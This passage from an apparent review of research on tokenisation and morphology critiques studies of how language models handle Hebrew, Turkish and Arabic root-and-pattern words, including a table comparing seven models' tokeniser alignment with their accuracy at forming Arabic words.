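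Samo and Merlo conclude that Hebrew needs tokens that keep the word form intact, while both large and small tokens work for Turkish. But they describe ELECTRA as multilingual, and it isn't. Clark and Luong (2020) describe the released models as English-only in *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA*, and the page for Google's *electra-base-discriminator*, the version Samo and Merlo used, also labels it English. The Hebrew comparison is therefore between a model that had learned Hebrew and one that had learned little or no Hebrew. This could explain the gap even if tokenisation had no effect.

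A second experiment also weakens the conclusion. When each sentence contained only the verb, ELECTRA scored nearly as well as AlephBERT in Hebrew, except on the two causative forms, which it often confused. Single letters must therefore carry much of the information about the pattern. In full sentences, the average covered about 103 tokens in Hebrew but only 32 in Turkish, so the other tokens probably obscured the Hebrew verb's contribution.

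ELECTRA could distinguish the Turkish forms without having learned Turkish, so a transparent suffix seems to remain recognisable in almost any tokenisation. AlephBERT received most verbs as single tokens and could have stored each one's meaning, so its success doesn't show that it separates roots from patterns.

### Productive use of Arabic roots

*Morphemes Without Borders* compared the tokenisers of seven language models with the models' ability to form Arabic words. It tested the tokenisers on newspaper text that linguists had divided into morphemes. It calculated what share of the true boundaries each tokeniser found, what share of the boundaries it placed were true, and how many morphemes stayed whole within a token.

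Each model received a root and a pattern and had to produce the resulting word. Arabic grammarians name patterns with the consonants *f-ʿ-l*, so applying *fiʿāl* to the invented root *x-f-s* gives *xifās*. The test had 130 words with real roots and 100 with invented ones, and the prompt included one worked example. All figures except tokens per word are percentages.

| Model | Tokens per word | True boundaries found | Own boundaries correct | Morphemes kept whole | Correct, real roots | Correct, nonce roots |
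|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 56.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 85.2 | 23.1 | 33.0 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 83.7 | 66.9 | 20.0 |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 52.0 |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 22.4 | 19.3 | 49.7 | 43.9 | 29.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 33.2 | 24.0 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 27.2 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 26.2 | 10.0 |

Models that kept more morphemes whole weren't consistently better at forming words. GPT-4 splits Arabic into tiny pieces and GPT-4o doesn't, but both formed nearly all the words correctly. ALLaM, a model developed for Arabic, keeps most morphemes whole because it rarely splits words, yet it did poorly on nonce roots. Some of its errors suggest that stored words interfered. For example, when asked for *nifāġ*, it produced the real word *nāfiʿ* ("useful").

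The study concludes that alignment with morphemes is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming new words. The claim that it is not necessary is well supported, since GPT-4o's tokeniser places most of its boundaries wrongly and the model still formed 97 per cent of the nonce words. Showing that alignment is not sufficient would require a model that fails despite having a well-aligned tokeniser, and none of the seven models has one. Fanar's tokeniser is based on the morpheme-aware MorphBPE, but it found only a fifth of the boundaries, while Farasa, a program designed to segment Arabic, found 92 per cent.

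The alignment scores also do not measure what the models had to do. They are based on consecutive segments, so a tokeniser could score perfectly by separating prefixes and suffixes without isolating a root. Differences in the models' size and training could easily outweigh any effect of their tokenisers. Because the prompt supplies both the root and the pattern, a model can insert the root's consonants into the pattern one by one without knowing what the word means.

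Larger tests show that strong models still depend partly on familiarity. Reda and colleagues asked seven models for specific forms of Arabic verbs, nouns and adjectives, using more than 600,000 test items. GPT-5.4 did best. If errors in short vowels are ignored, it got 83.9 per cent right for forms that occur in a large Arabic frequency list and 71.1 per cent for forms that don't. The forms missing from the list may still have occurred in its pretraining text, and many also have rare combinations of grammatical features, so novelty alone doesn't explain the gap.

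GPT-5.4 was much worse at recognising that a requested form doesn't exist, getting only 12.5 per cent correct. *Maktab* ("office"), for instance, has no feminine form. Adding the feminine ending gives *maktaba*, which means "library", so a model that combines parts mechanically will produce a real word with the wrong meaning.

### How far the English results carry over

Findings about English prefixes and suffixes apply most directly to the pieces attached at the start and end of Hebrew and Arabic words. Separating the prefix for *and* or *that* from a Hebrew noun is much like separating *un-* from an English adjective, and it similarly helps the model recognise the rest of the word. As in English, consistent tokens also seem to help, since Amharic models did better when related words shared a root token.

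The remedies are harder to apply to these languages. Hofmann and colleagues could improve BERT's input by moving a boundary or inserting a hyphen, but no boundary can separate *maktūb* into the root *k-t-b* and a pattern. A tokeniser has to rearrange the letters, add separate tokens for roots, or leave the model to infer the root from smaller pieces. The problem is rare in English, where it appears in pairs such as *sing* and *sang* that a model can simply store.

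The Arabic results cannot answer the question about *tribalize* either. A comparable test would put a familiar root into a familiar pattern that it doesn't normally take and ask the model what the new word means. None of the experiments does this, because the Arabic ones test the form of a word and the Hebrew and Amharic ones use existing words.
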